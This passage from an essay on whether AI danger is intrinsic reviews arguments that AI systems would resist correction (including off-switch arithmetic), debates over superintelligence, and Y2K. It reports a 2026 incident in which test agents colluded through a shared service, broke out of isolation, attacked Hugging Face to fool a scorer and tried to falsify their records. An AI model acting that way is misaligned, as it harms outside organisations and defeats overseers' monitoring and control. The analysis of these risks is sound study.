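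Developers can check what a system does in training, but different aims may produce the same behaviour there. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this on a small scale in 2022 with a program that learned to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program usually ran past it to the end, because it had learned to play well without learning to look for the coin.

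The next premise is that most aims make survival and power useful. Suppose that a system will achieve its aim with probability s if it keeps running, that people will switch it off first with probability q, and that nobody else will then finish the job. Its chance of success is

(1 − q) × s.

Whatever its aim, the system can improve this chance by lowering q. If s is 90 per cent and q is 20 per cent, the chance of success is 72 per cent, and disabling the off switch would raise it to 90 per cent. Money, computing power and influence can also improve the chance of success by raising s. To pursue these things, the system would only have to plan ahead and predict what people will do; it would not need to fear death or love power.

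The last premise is that a capable system would resist correction. If developers notice a bad aim, they will try to change it. A system that plans for its present aim could predict that it would stop pursuing that aim after the change, so it would have a reason to prevent the change. A weak system could do little to prevent it, but a stronger one might behave well until its developers could no longer stop it. In that case, their tests would not reveal the danger.

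The second premise depends on what kind of system developers build. In the comments below *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimisation process, giving the example of a program that alternates between two states for ever. Another reader replied with a scoring rule that gives alternation the highest score, so that the program counts as maximising something. Roko answered that, under a definition that broad, every possible agent maximises something. If he is right, we cannot tell whether a system will seek power just from knowing that it is an optimiser. We also need to know whether it plans far ahead and finds ways around obstacles.

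The argument also requires all of its premises to be true. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) splits the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, into four premises, the first being that present techniques can reach superintelligence. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the six premises of a similar argument probabilities of between 40 and 95 per cent. Multiplied together, these gave a probability of about 5 per cent for an existential catastrophe by 2070, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. A 5 per cent risk is very high when everyone's life is at stake, but it is far from the certainty in the book's title.

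### What a nanofactory lacks

Of these claims, only the one about feasibility clearly applies to a nanofactory too, since nobody knows whether people can build one either. Engineers would design a nanofactory part by part and know each part's purpose. The machine would have no aims that extra power could serve, and it would not resist repair when it broke down.

A free-living replicator is a little closer to AGI, because mutations could change its behaviour in ways its designers never intended. But it could get past a new defence only if the right mutation happened to occur, whereas the superintelligence that den Otter described could work out a way past it in advance.

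Another difference is in what people want to buy. Drexler removed the danger of runaway copying from nanotechnology by leaving out abilities that a factory does not need, such as digesting wood. In 2019 he proposed something similar for AI, with many specialised services that each do a limited task in place of one agent with broad aims. This is harder for AI because planning over many steps and getting around obstacles make an agent useful, so customers will pay for those abilities.

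### The dam that causes its own failure

In an argument on the discussion site LessWrong around 2010, one commenter thought that this story required too many assumptions. The commenter compared the machine described by the Singularity Institute to a dam that deliberately causes its own failure, which is harder to believe in than a dam that might burst. Such a machine, the commenter argued, would be very difficult to produce and would also need an incentive to do harm, so why was nanotechnology not the more likely danger? A related objection in the same argument was that an intelligent machine with no particular drive would do nothing, so the urge to expand would have to come from somewhere.

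Another participant replied that the risk of grey goo comes from one mechanism, self-copying, while "just about any mistake in an AI could kill us". The participant added that engineers building a replicator would recognise the danger and take great care, whereas AI developers might not. Someone else compared AI developers to people who build a nuclear power station without knowing what the critical mass is, and employ engineers who dismiss critical mass as science fiction.

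The claim about "any mistake" is too strong, because most mistakes in a program just make it useless. A mistake in an AI system is most dangerous if it changes what the system pursues but leaves its abilities intact. Training can easily produce mistakes of this kind, because it rewards good performance regardless of the aim behind it. The program that ran past the coin, for example, had done well throughout its training.

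In the argument from aims, the system is trying to do its job, or something close to it, and the harm to people is a side effect. The image of the dam is also misleading because it suggests that the machine must want a disaster. If expansion helps with the job, the urge to expand needs no separate source. The argument does not establish how often training produces a system that pursues one aim over a long period, which only experiments can settle.

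A participant in the LessWrong discussion of Ben Goertzel's "Scary Idea" post (2010) thought that people already lived with something similar. In this participant's view, political parties chase campaign funds, companies chase money without creating anything of value, and hardly anyone can stop them, although none of these organisations is as intelligent as one well-educated person. Another participant pointed out that people were still better off than a hundred years earlier. Such organisations also depend on employees who can refuse to take part, and Gubrud expected automation to remove that restraint.

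### Would a clever machine be kind?

Some researchers still hold a version of Yudkowsky's early hope that a conscience would come with intelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who told *El País* in April 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to values such as the wrongness of killing everyone.

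Ben Goertzel, who was building an AGI system called OpenCog, was less sure. He had once been the Singularity Institute's director of research, and the institute had helped to pay for OpenCog, but its supporters were now telling him that his work might kill everyone. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that he had never seen a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself from four premises:

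1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people cannot stop it, which he called a "hard takeoff".
4. Unless its designers can prove that it is friendly, an AGI that goes through a hard takeoff will very probably not respect people's right to exist.

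Goertzel found the first premise plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He was more doubtful about the second, because human values have changed a great deal, take many forms and seem fairly robust. But all those changes took place among people, who share basic needs and have to live with each other. A machine with roughly human values would have neither constraint to keep its values close to ours.

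In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that a superintelligence would need empathy, because if it destroyed people it would permanently lose the gains from cooperating with them. Another asked him how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium. He said he had none, since he could not cooperate with it. His answer helped his opponents, because people might have just as little to offer a superintelligence.

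Others appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything still gains by trading with less able people. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary does better to operate and leave the typing to him. But one participant replied that this argument considers only two options, trading with people or ignoring them. A superintelligence could also use their land, their energy or even their bodies for something else. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from roughly 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. The animals could still pull ploughs, but tractors did it more cheaply and farmers had other uses for the pasture.

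These replies establish that a superintelligence would not necessarily need people, but not that it would be indifferent to them. Goertzel's first premise is about minds picked at random, whereas developers train AI systems largely on human writing and reward them for being helpful. This makes complete indifference to people less likely, although the coin experiment shows that a system can learn something slightly different from what its trainers meant.

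### Speed and warning

Goertzel also replied that a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until some AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He wanted researchers to start with simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. People could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity.

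He saw no point in waiting for a proof of safety. Any proof would depend on current physics, which might turn out to be wrong, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody has. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. Such unpredictability is a good reason not to expect a proof, but it is also a reason to worry about building the system.

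Goertzel was much more worried that "nasty humans" would use early AGIs for massive destruction. He also thought that people might need AGI to cure diseases and to protect them from other new technologies. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he and Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's director, agreed that humanity was on a risky course in general. The institute concluded that someone had to solve the problem of friendliness first, while Goertzel thought that researchers could solve it only by building things. In 2010 he had named Nick Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea, but Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made a long and influential case for something close to it.

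Experiments on early systems are less useful if powerful systems behave differently from weak ones. In a 2008 comment on *Raised in Technophilia*, Lara Foster thought AI and nanotechnology differed in this way. She expected a nanotechnology accident to poison a water supply, kill several thousand people and lead to strict regulation. An AI that kept improving itself seemed more dangerous to her, because people might at first be convinced that it was acting in their interest and see the problem only after it had become far more intelligent than they were.

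Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, thinks the evidence is already against such a scenario. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (October 2025), he and Ben Romdhane drew on Bostrom and on Yudkowsky and Soares to analyse how AI might threaten humanity. The next month, in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, he compared the argument with the record of 2023 to 2025 and rejected it.

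El Louadi starts with the "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently clever machine would design a better one, which would design a better one still. El Louadi found no AI system that had kept improving itself without people, and he credits people with every major advance of the period. Performance had risen smoothly as developers used more computing power and data, with no sudden acceleration. Progress had also become more expensive. Yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly improvement on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI systems, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

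The exam results are weak evidence, because nobody can score more than 100 per cent and the best systems were already close to 90. The smooth curve measures how well a system predicts text, so it is little evidence about the system's aims. Sixty years without an intelligence explosion don't prove much either, since for most of that time no machine could have designed a better machine. His record also ends in November 2025, and AI companies have since reported that their systems do a growing share of the research on new ones, though people still supervise it and set its direction. In any case, the argument from aims does not require an explosion. A system that became capable enough over twenty years could resist correction just as well as one that did so in a week.

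El Louadi also notes that AI systems tend to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. He takes this flattery as a sign of deference, the opposite of seeking power. But it is also a mild case of misalignment, because developers did not intend it. Trainers rewarded the answers that people liked, and the systems learned to please them. Flattery therefore supports the premise that training gives imperfect control over aims, but not the premise about power.

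El Louadi also calls talk of extinction an "ideological distraction". Following Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, he argues that it draws attention away from unemployment, surveillance and the concentration of computing power. In his view, it also lets a few large companies present themselves as the only people who can keep AI safe. Some companies may well use the argument in this way, but their motives do not make it false. Yudkowsky and Soares are unlikely to be trying to help these companies, since they want governments to forbid what the companies are trying to build. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out faster progress later.

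### Whose aim is it?

If training gave a powerful AI system an aim that nobody wanted, Joseph Pitt, who blamed failed brakes on whoever made or maintained them, would presumably call this the developers' mistake. In one sense he would be right, because people choose the training method and the data. Yudkowsky likewise blamed himself when he saw what his 1997 design would have done.

For safety purposes, however, the aim is also the machine's own. Unlike failed brakes, which do not react when the driver tries something else, a capable system with an unintended aim could react, and it might keep pursuing that aim after its developers had realised their mistake and told it to stop. The aim is the machine's own only in the sense that anyone who wants to predict the system has to know what it is aiming at, since predictions based on the developers' intentions would be wrong. This does not require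 the system to have consciousness or free will.

Deciding who is to blame therefore does not settle whether the danger is intrinsic, since careful and well-meaning people also make errors. With AGI, the main disagreement is over what ordinary care can achieve. El Louadi writes that standard techniques have cut catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude year after year, though he gives no figures. If this is true and remains true for much more capable systems, careful developers will be safe and any disaster will result from negligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think even the most careful developer would fail, because nobody yet knows a method that works.

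Yudkowsky and Soares's claim covers only superintelligence built with anything like present techniques. Researchers might find another method that gives AI the intended aims, just as engineers found a reactor design that stays cool without pumps. Until researchers find one, Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build a superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes the text of a treaty that would forbid its parties to develop one. The treaty would also forbid work that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it. Such a ban would stop even careful laboratories, which is reasonable only if care is not enough to make superintelligence safe.

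## Is safety a property of an AI model or of its use?

Yudkowsky and Soares look for the danger in the system that developers train. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that nobody can judge whether such a system is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) appeared in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. The "model" in the title is the trained program itself, apart from the products and safeguards that a company builds around it.

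### One email, two purposes

Suppose someone asks a model to write an email telling an employee that a project is due today and she must click a link. Either her manager or a thief who wants her password could send this email. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nothing in the text of the email is malicious. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which is not shown to the model. To be sure that a model never helped with this kind of fraud, its developers would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

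The same problem arises with biological weapons. Much of the information is already on the internet, and would-be attackers struggle mainly with practical work, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Most of the questions they would ask a model are ordinary questions about biology. Propagandists, too, can do without false statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading content contributed about 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false content did. A model that refused to write anything false would still summarise real news stories, and the propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards.

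Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. They listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. Many developers therefore refuse all requests for nude images. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing all requests for emails would be hard to justify.

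They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email filters and lists of malicious websites stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. A company can also review all of an account's requests, perhaps hundreds, which together reveal much more than any single one. They want outsiders to test how far a model could help an attacker, because a developer that found its own model useful for hacking would have to admit to releasing it anyway. They think people still treat safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were one. A company could then certify a model as safe and be liable only if that guarantee failed.

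This claim is narrower than Pitt's neutrality thesis, because a model could reflect its makers' values and still be unable to tell whether its user is a manager or a thief.

Developers can supply some of the missing context. They could check that a user works at a recognised laboratory before letting a model answer advanced questions about viruses, or train the model to leave out the details an attacker would need. Neither measure would stop the fraudulent email, which contains no specialist knowledge. The argument is therefore strongest where harmful and harmless outputs are identical, and weaker where serious harm requires unusual detail.

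In May 2024 Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some of their points were important and others wrong. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model, while other safeguards belong in the product around it or in the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill and care, so he thought blanket statements ruling out either approach were unhelpful.

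O'Keefe asks whether changing a model can make people safer, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can tell from the model alone that it is safe. Both sides can be right, just as better brakes make most car journeys safer even though nobody can work out the risk of a journey from the brakes alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse has some use. How much it does against determined people is still disputed, but the work of Esvelt's group favours Narayanan and Kapoor, at least for models that anyone can download and retrain.

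### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a fuller position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a very capable system will acquire power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from acquiring power. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, making it fall back to a safe state when something fails, and stopping it automatically when it passes a set limit.

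They hold the companies that develop and deploy AI responsible for accidents. In many cases they expect the market to punish carelessness, with regulators filling the gaps. Their evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. This sample is small, and it comes from an industry where anyone can see whose car has crashed. They acknowledge that the market did much less to restrain social media companies, because it is very hard to trace a social harm to a particular product.

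They extend the argument about emails to a whole attack when they discuss misuse. A criminal might use a model to read public profiles, choose a target and write the message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and only the criminal's own software combines them.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could settle it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. A forecast of nuclear war is different, because no measurement taken today could establish whether one will happen.

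Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the risk because of how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it make important decisions. A system that behaved well only during testing could get past this check. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect advances in AI to help people detect it.

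They also consider an AI agent that escapes from an obscure company and copies itself. They class this as misalignment and answer that defences against human attackers would work against it too. This must be right up to a point, since a hospital needs secure computers whoever is trying to break into them. But those defences would have to withstand an attacker that works faster than people and never tires.

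In a follow-up guide in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the effects of a powerful technology arise from complex interactions between the technology and people, and so are seldom predictable from the logic of the technology alone. As an example, they said that most observers were surprised when a chatbot's constant flattery harmed some users.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to misuse in May, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They conceded that one of their main reasons for expecting gradual change does not apply to misuse. Companies need years to reorganise their work around a new technology, but an attacker can use it at once. The risk therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They still opposed keeping powerful models out of circulation, because AI has no bottleneck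 like enriched uranium. Its techniques are widely known, and rivals can match the leading models within months.

A day later the two and several colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. They found it misleading, partly because the prompt was thousands of lines long. But they accepted that evidence was mounting that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused.

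### When the system takes the harmful step itself

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that their argument was mainly about misuse and applied less strongly to accidents. Agents that work for hours without supervision show why. A model that writes a fraudulent email lacks information about how the email will be used, because a person takes the harmful step later. An agent that breaks into a company's computers takes the harmful step itself, and it has much of the context that the first model lacks. It has its instructions, has found the computers, and usually has enough information to infer that they belong to somebody else.

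Their advice about where to put defences does carry over, because a locked network keeps an agent inside whether or not the agent understands that it should stay there.

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argued that checking a finished product before it goes on sale, as governments usually do, could come too late for AI. AI could do serious harm during development and testing, because a capable system might find ways to affect the world outside its test. The usual check works for cars because a faulty brake line doesn't threaten the public until the car is on the road.

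He also doubted that tests reveal how a system will behave afterwards. In one of his examples, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to prevent simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria paused the program at every mutation, measured the new organism's copying rate in a separate test and deleted the organism if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it.

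In doubting catastrophic misalignment, Narayanan and Kapoor assume that bad systems will fail early, in tests where failure does little damage. But in July 2026, a test damaged a company that had no part in it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to exploit that weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text. The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

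Two accounts of what followed appeared in August. One was OpenAI's own *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them are on the staff of METR, which tests AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

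Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks began to look for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave each other messages through a shared internal service. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

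Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board between 8 and 13 July. Some agents got out onto the internet, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained access to parts of the systems that run its service and copied private code. OpenAI describes this as an attempt to find the solutions to the tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

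OpenAI set the task, but no person chose the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the other agents cheat. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. In one case, an agent judged that another was acting maliciously and declined to join.

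Many agents were also acting on requests from other agents. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents that investigators picked at random had worked on something that came from it, directly or through others. OpenAI trains its models to work together in some settings, so the agents may have treated these requests as legitimate instructions. If so, each agent's decision to join was less free than it looks, but the chain of requests still started with an agent.

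People at OpenAI made several mistakes that gave the agents the opportunity. They left impossible tasks in the test, although ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be exploited in the intended way. They also connected agents that were supposed to be isolated to the same internal service. Above all, they missed or underrated early signs. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (Forlini, 2026) reports that agents had been working together long before the attack. In May, an agent that could not open a file it needed left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", and others soon began leaving notes too.

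On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an earlier run of the same test, found that the agents were using the internal service as a message board, and decided not to stop the run. A week later the service broke down, and staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for handling such incidents still did not realise what the message board meant. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

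### A faulty set-up or a faulty model?

This incident can be read as an error of use, since OpenAI ran a dangerous test in an insecure environment and ignored the warning. The company calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Perrow's normal accidents also result from unplanned combinations, but the models in this incident searched for further weaknesses, which the stuck valve at Three Mile Island could not do.

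A later OpenAI experiment supports this reading. The company repeated the hacking tasks with the instructions and software that surround its models in its commercial products, and found that attempts to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's view well, since the model was the same and only its surroundings had changed. But the result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. A hundredfold drop may also not be enough. If a model broke into something in 5 per cent of runs, the drop would leave one run in 2,000. A company that launched 20,000 agents would still expect ten break-ins, and one may be enough if the agents share their discoveries.

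The attack can also be read as a failure of the model, because nobody asked for it and the instructions excluded it. An ordinary program in the same badly secured test would have failed its impossible task and stopped. These agents kept looking for a way through, and OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to their training. In one training exercise, an agent had to rebuild software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the copy as a success. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating and the probing of systems outside the task both became more common in the training runs that contributed to the incident. The tendency was therefore already in the model when the July test began, which is a good example of what O'Keefe meant. Better training might have prevented the attack even with the same weak security.

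This training was itself a human mistake, but not an obviously careless one. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty exercises but cannot find them all among the enormous number it uses. It also says an unexpected shortcut is sometimes what a user wants, so trainers have trouble deciding which shortcuts to punish.

The incident also weakens a prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed agents trained by trial and error to maximise a single score over a long period, such as a boat in a racing game that kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. They thought that such agents would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI's agents had broader training than the boat, but they also pursued the score instead of the task, and they were effective enough to break into a well-defended company.

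OpenAI's staff meant well, so the result of the benign-user test depends on whether they took ordinary care, as it did with Fukushima. People who think ordinary care includes stopping a test after the alert of 27 June will blame the staff, while those who take it to mean what leading developers actually do will be more inclined to blame the technology, because OpenAI was not the only developer to have such an incident. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as the news agency Anadolu reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Here too the testers set the exercise and misconfigured it, and the models carried out the break-ins. How much this counts against the models depends on what they had grounds to believe. A model that mistakes a real company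 for the practice target is trying to do what its testers asked, which is closer to an ordinary accident than to what happened at OpenAI.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, all of them in 10 runs, or about one run in twelve. This count is useful because, unlike news reports of break-ins, it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. But the rate holds only for the tasks and safeguards in those runs.

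A change to either the set-up or the model would probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has promised to change both, and is tightening its networks and training its models to stay within their limits. Network security is the less dependable remedy, because it protects outsiders from a model with bad tendencies only if it has no gap that the model can find. The July agents found gaps that OpenAI's engineers did not know about, and more capable models will presumably find more. The tendencies of those models will therefore matter more, which is a reason to give O'Keefe's view more weight for agents than for emails.

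### From test agents to AGI

None of these systems was trying to take over anything. The agents at OpenAI carried out the attack only to get a passing score. The argument from aims predicts that a system will protect its ability to finish its own task, but Wijk and colleagues found agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the others. Agents acting as recruiters sometimes pressured them to do this. This is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in each agent, but not against power-seeking by a group, since the group gained access to more and more systems while some of its members dropped out.

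The agents also did not appear to be working against people. Some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, but in the reasoning the investigators read, the aim was always to fool the automatic scorer. The two reports disagree about how far this went. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All of these were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

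The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and a commenter on LessWrong criticised the company for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them, and found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

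They did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an article by the technology site The Decoder, lists further questions METR wants outsiders to answer, such as whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. Until someone answers them, nobody can say whether better training exercises would remove the July agents' habit, or whether training for persistence tends to produce such habits in general. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about superintelligence depends partly on the answer.

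The tests also involved hacking, with safeguards turned off and many tasks that were impossible, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would misbehave while booking flights or writing reports. An AGI could behave better because it understood its instructions better, or worse because it had more ways to get around them.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. The attack was unusually easy to study because the agents wrote out their plans in plain language, including their plans to cheat, and seldom tried to hide them from human readers.

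## Y2K: a hidden defect, and what preparation proves

Harm can also come from a flaw that has no aim and that nobody exploits. In the late 1990s, many people feared that programs that stored the year as two digits might treat 2000 as 1900, and that a great many would fail at about the same time. Governments and companies spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster.

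### Two missing digits

In *New Initials, Old Issues*, Loeb (2026) explains the arithmetic with a person born in 1950. In 1999 a program could subtract 50 from 99 and get the right age, 49. A year later it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. Some programs would keep running because they hardly depended on the date. Others would accept and store the wrong number, or stop working altogether, and it was almost impossible to predict which would happen.

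Some Y2K errors appeared years before 2000. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post, quotes several from a talk by Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led teams of consultants working on the problem. In 1992, for example, Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

Programmers meant no harm by shortening years to two digits. Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, and shorter dates saved money. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), called this an "innocuous short-term solution". Programmers expected owners to replace their systems long before the missing digits mattered. But two American standards for exchanging data, from 1968 and 1971, allowed two-digit years,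 and the practice continued after memory became cheaper. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about it in 1971, but few people listened.

By the benign-user test, the danger was intrinsic to programs that stored years as two digits, though not to computers in general, so the remedy was to change the programs. Many people feared any single failure less than the possibility that failures in power, banking and telephone networks would trigger one another, much as in Perrow's normal accidents.

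### Finding and fixing the dates

Preparation for Y2K began with listing computer systems. In 1997 GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, told federal agencies to identify their essential systems, plan how to convert them, and set aside enough resources to test them before 1 January 2000. Most organisations had no complete inventory of their systems, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded to help governments share what they learned.

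Programmers could then rewrite the dates with four digits, or keep two digits and add a rule for reading them. With a "pivot year" of 30, for example, a program reads 29 as 2029 and 30 as 1930. This method, called windowing, only postpones the problem. The Senate committee warned in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that systems with different pivot years could also misread each other's dates.

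Testing was unusually easy because engineers could set a system's clock forward and watch what happened. Thomas describes how Chrysler did this at a car plant in Michigan in 1997. The security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. The clocks that recorded working hours also failed, so the company could not have paid its staff. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test on a reactor's computers. It expected no problems, but the computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down.

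Nobody could move the deadline, and auditors, Visa and the American government added pressure. Auditors told companies that they would need proof that their critical systems would keep working. Visa prepared to fine banks up to £10,000 a month if their systems were not ready. President Clinton set up a council in February 1998 to coordinate the American effort, and a congressman published quarterly report cards on the federal agencies. A law passed that October limited the liability of companies that shared information about the problem in good faith. The agencies reported that the share of their critical systems that was ready rose from 19 per cent in August 1997 to 99 per cent in October 1999 (Willemssen, 2000, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, GAO testimony to Congress).

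Most other countries started later. About 120 of them sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and John Koskinen, who chaired Clinton's council, guessed that half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries took part in the next meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun a serious national effort.

### What it cost and what still failed

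The US Department of Commerce estimated that American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion on Y2K. Roughly $8.5 billion of this was federal money, up from an estimate of $2.3 billion in February 1997, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*. The worldwide total is much less certain. The Cooperation Center put private spending at $200 billion, while a *Newsweek* journalist estimated $500 billion in all. Some of the money bought equipment that organisations would soon have needed anyway.

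Some systems failed despite this work. Willemssen told Congress that one of the Defense Department's satellite intelligence systems stopped processing data shortly after midnight Greenwich time and did not fully recover until 3 January. According to Thomas, a faulty Y2K repair caused the failure. Systems that warn pilots of dangerous winds broke down at eight American sites for up to two hours and 12 minutes, which could have affected flights in severe weather. More than 7,000 small merchants had not upgraded their credit card software, and the old software produced over 470,000 duplicate charges.

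The Senate committee also collected reports from abroad, which it could not check itself. A failed boiler pump left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heating, and a court in Bari, Italy, accidentally erased its data for 1999. One of the more serious failures, at a hospital in Sheffield, England, came to light only in May 2000. A computer had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and given 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

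The committee concluded that hundreds of problems had occurred but none had caused serious disruption. It thought the full number would never be known, because companies and countries had no incentive to report problems they could quietly fix. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described many there.

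### Was the repair necessary?

The Senate committee judged that the effort and expense had been justified. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money was wasted, and that a policy of "fix on failure", or repairing systems when they broke, would have been enough for all but a few critical ones.

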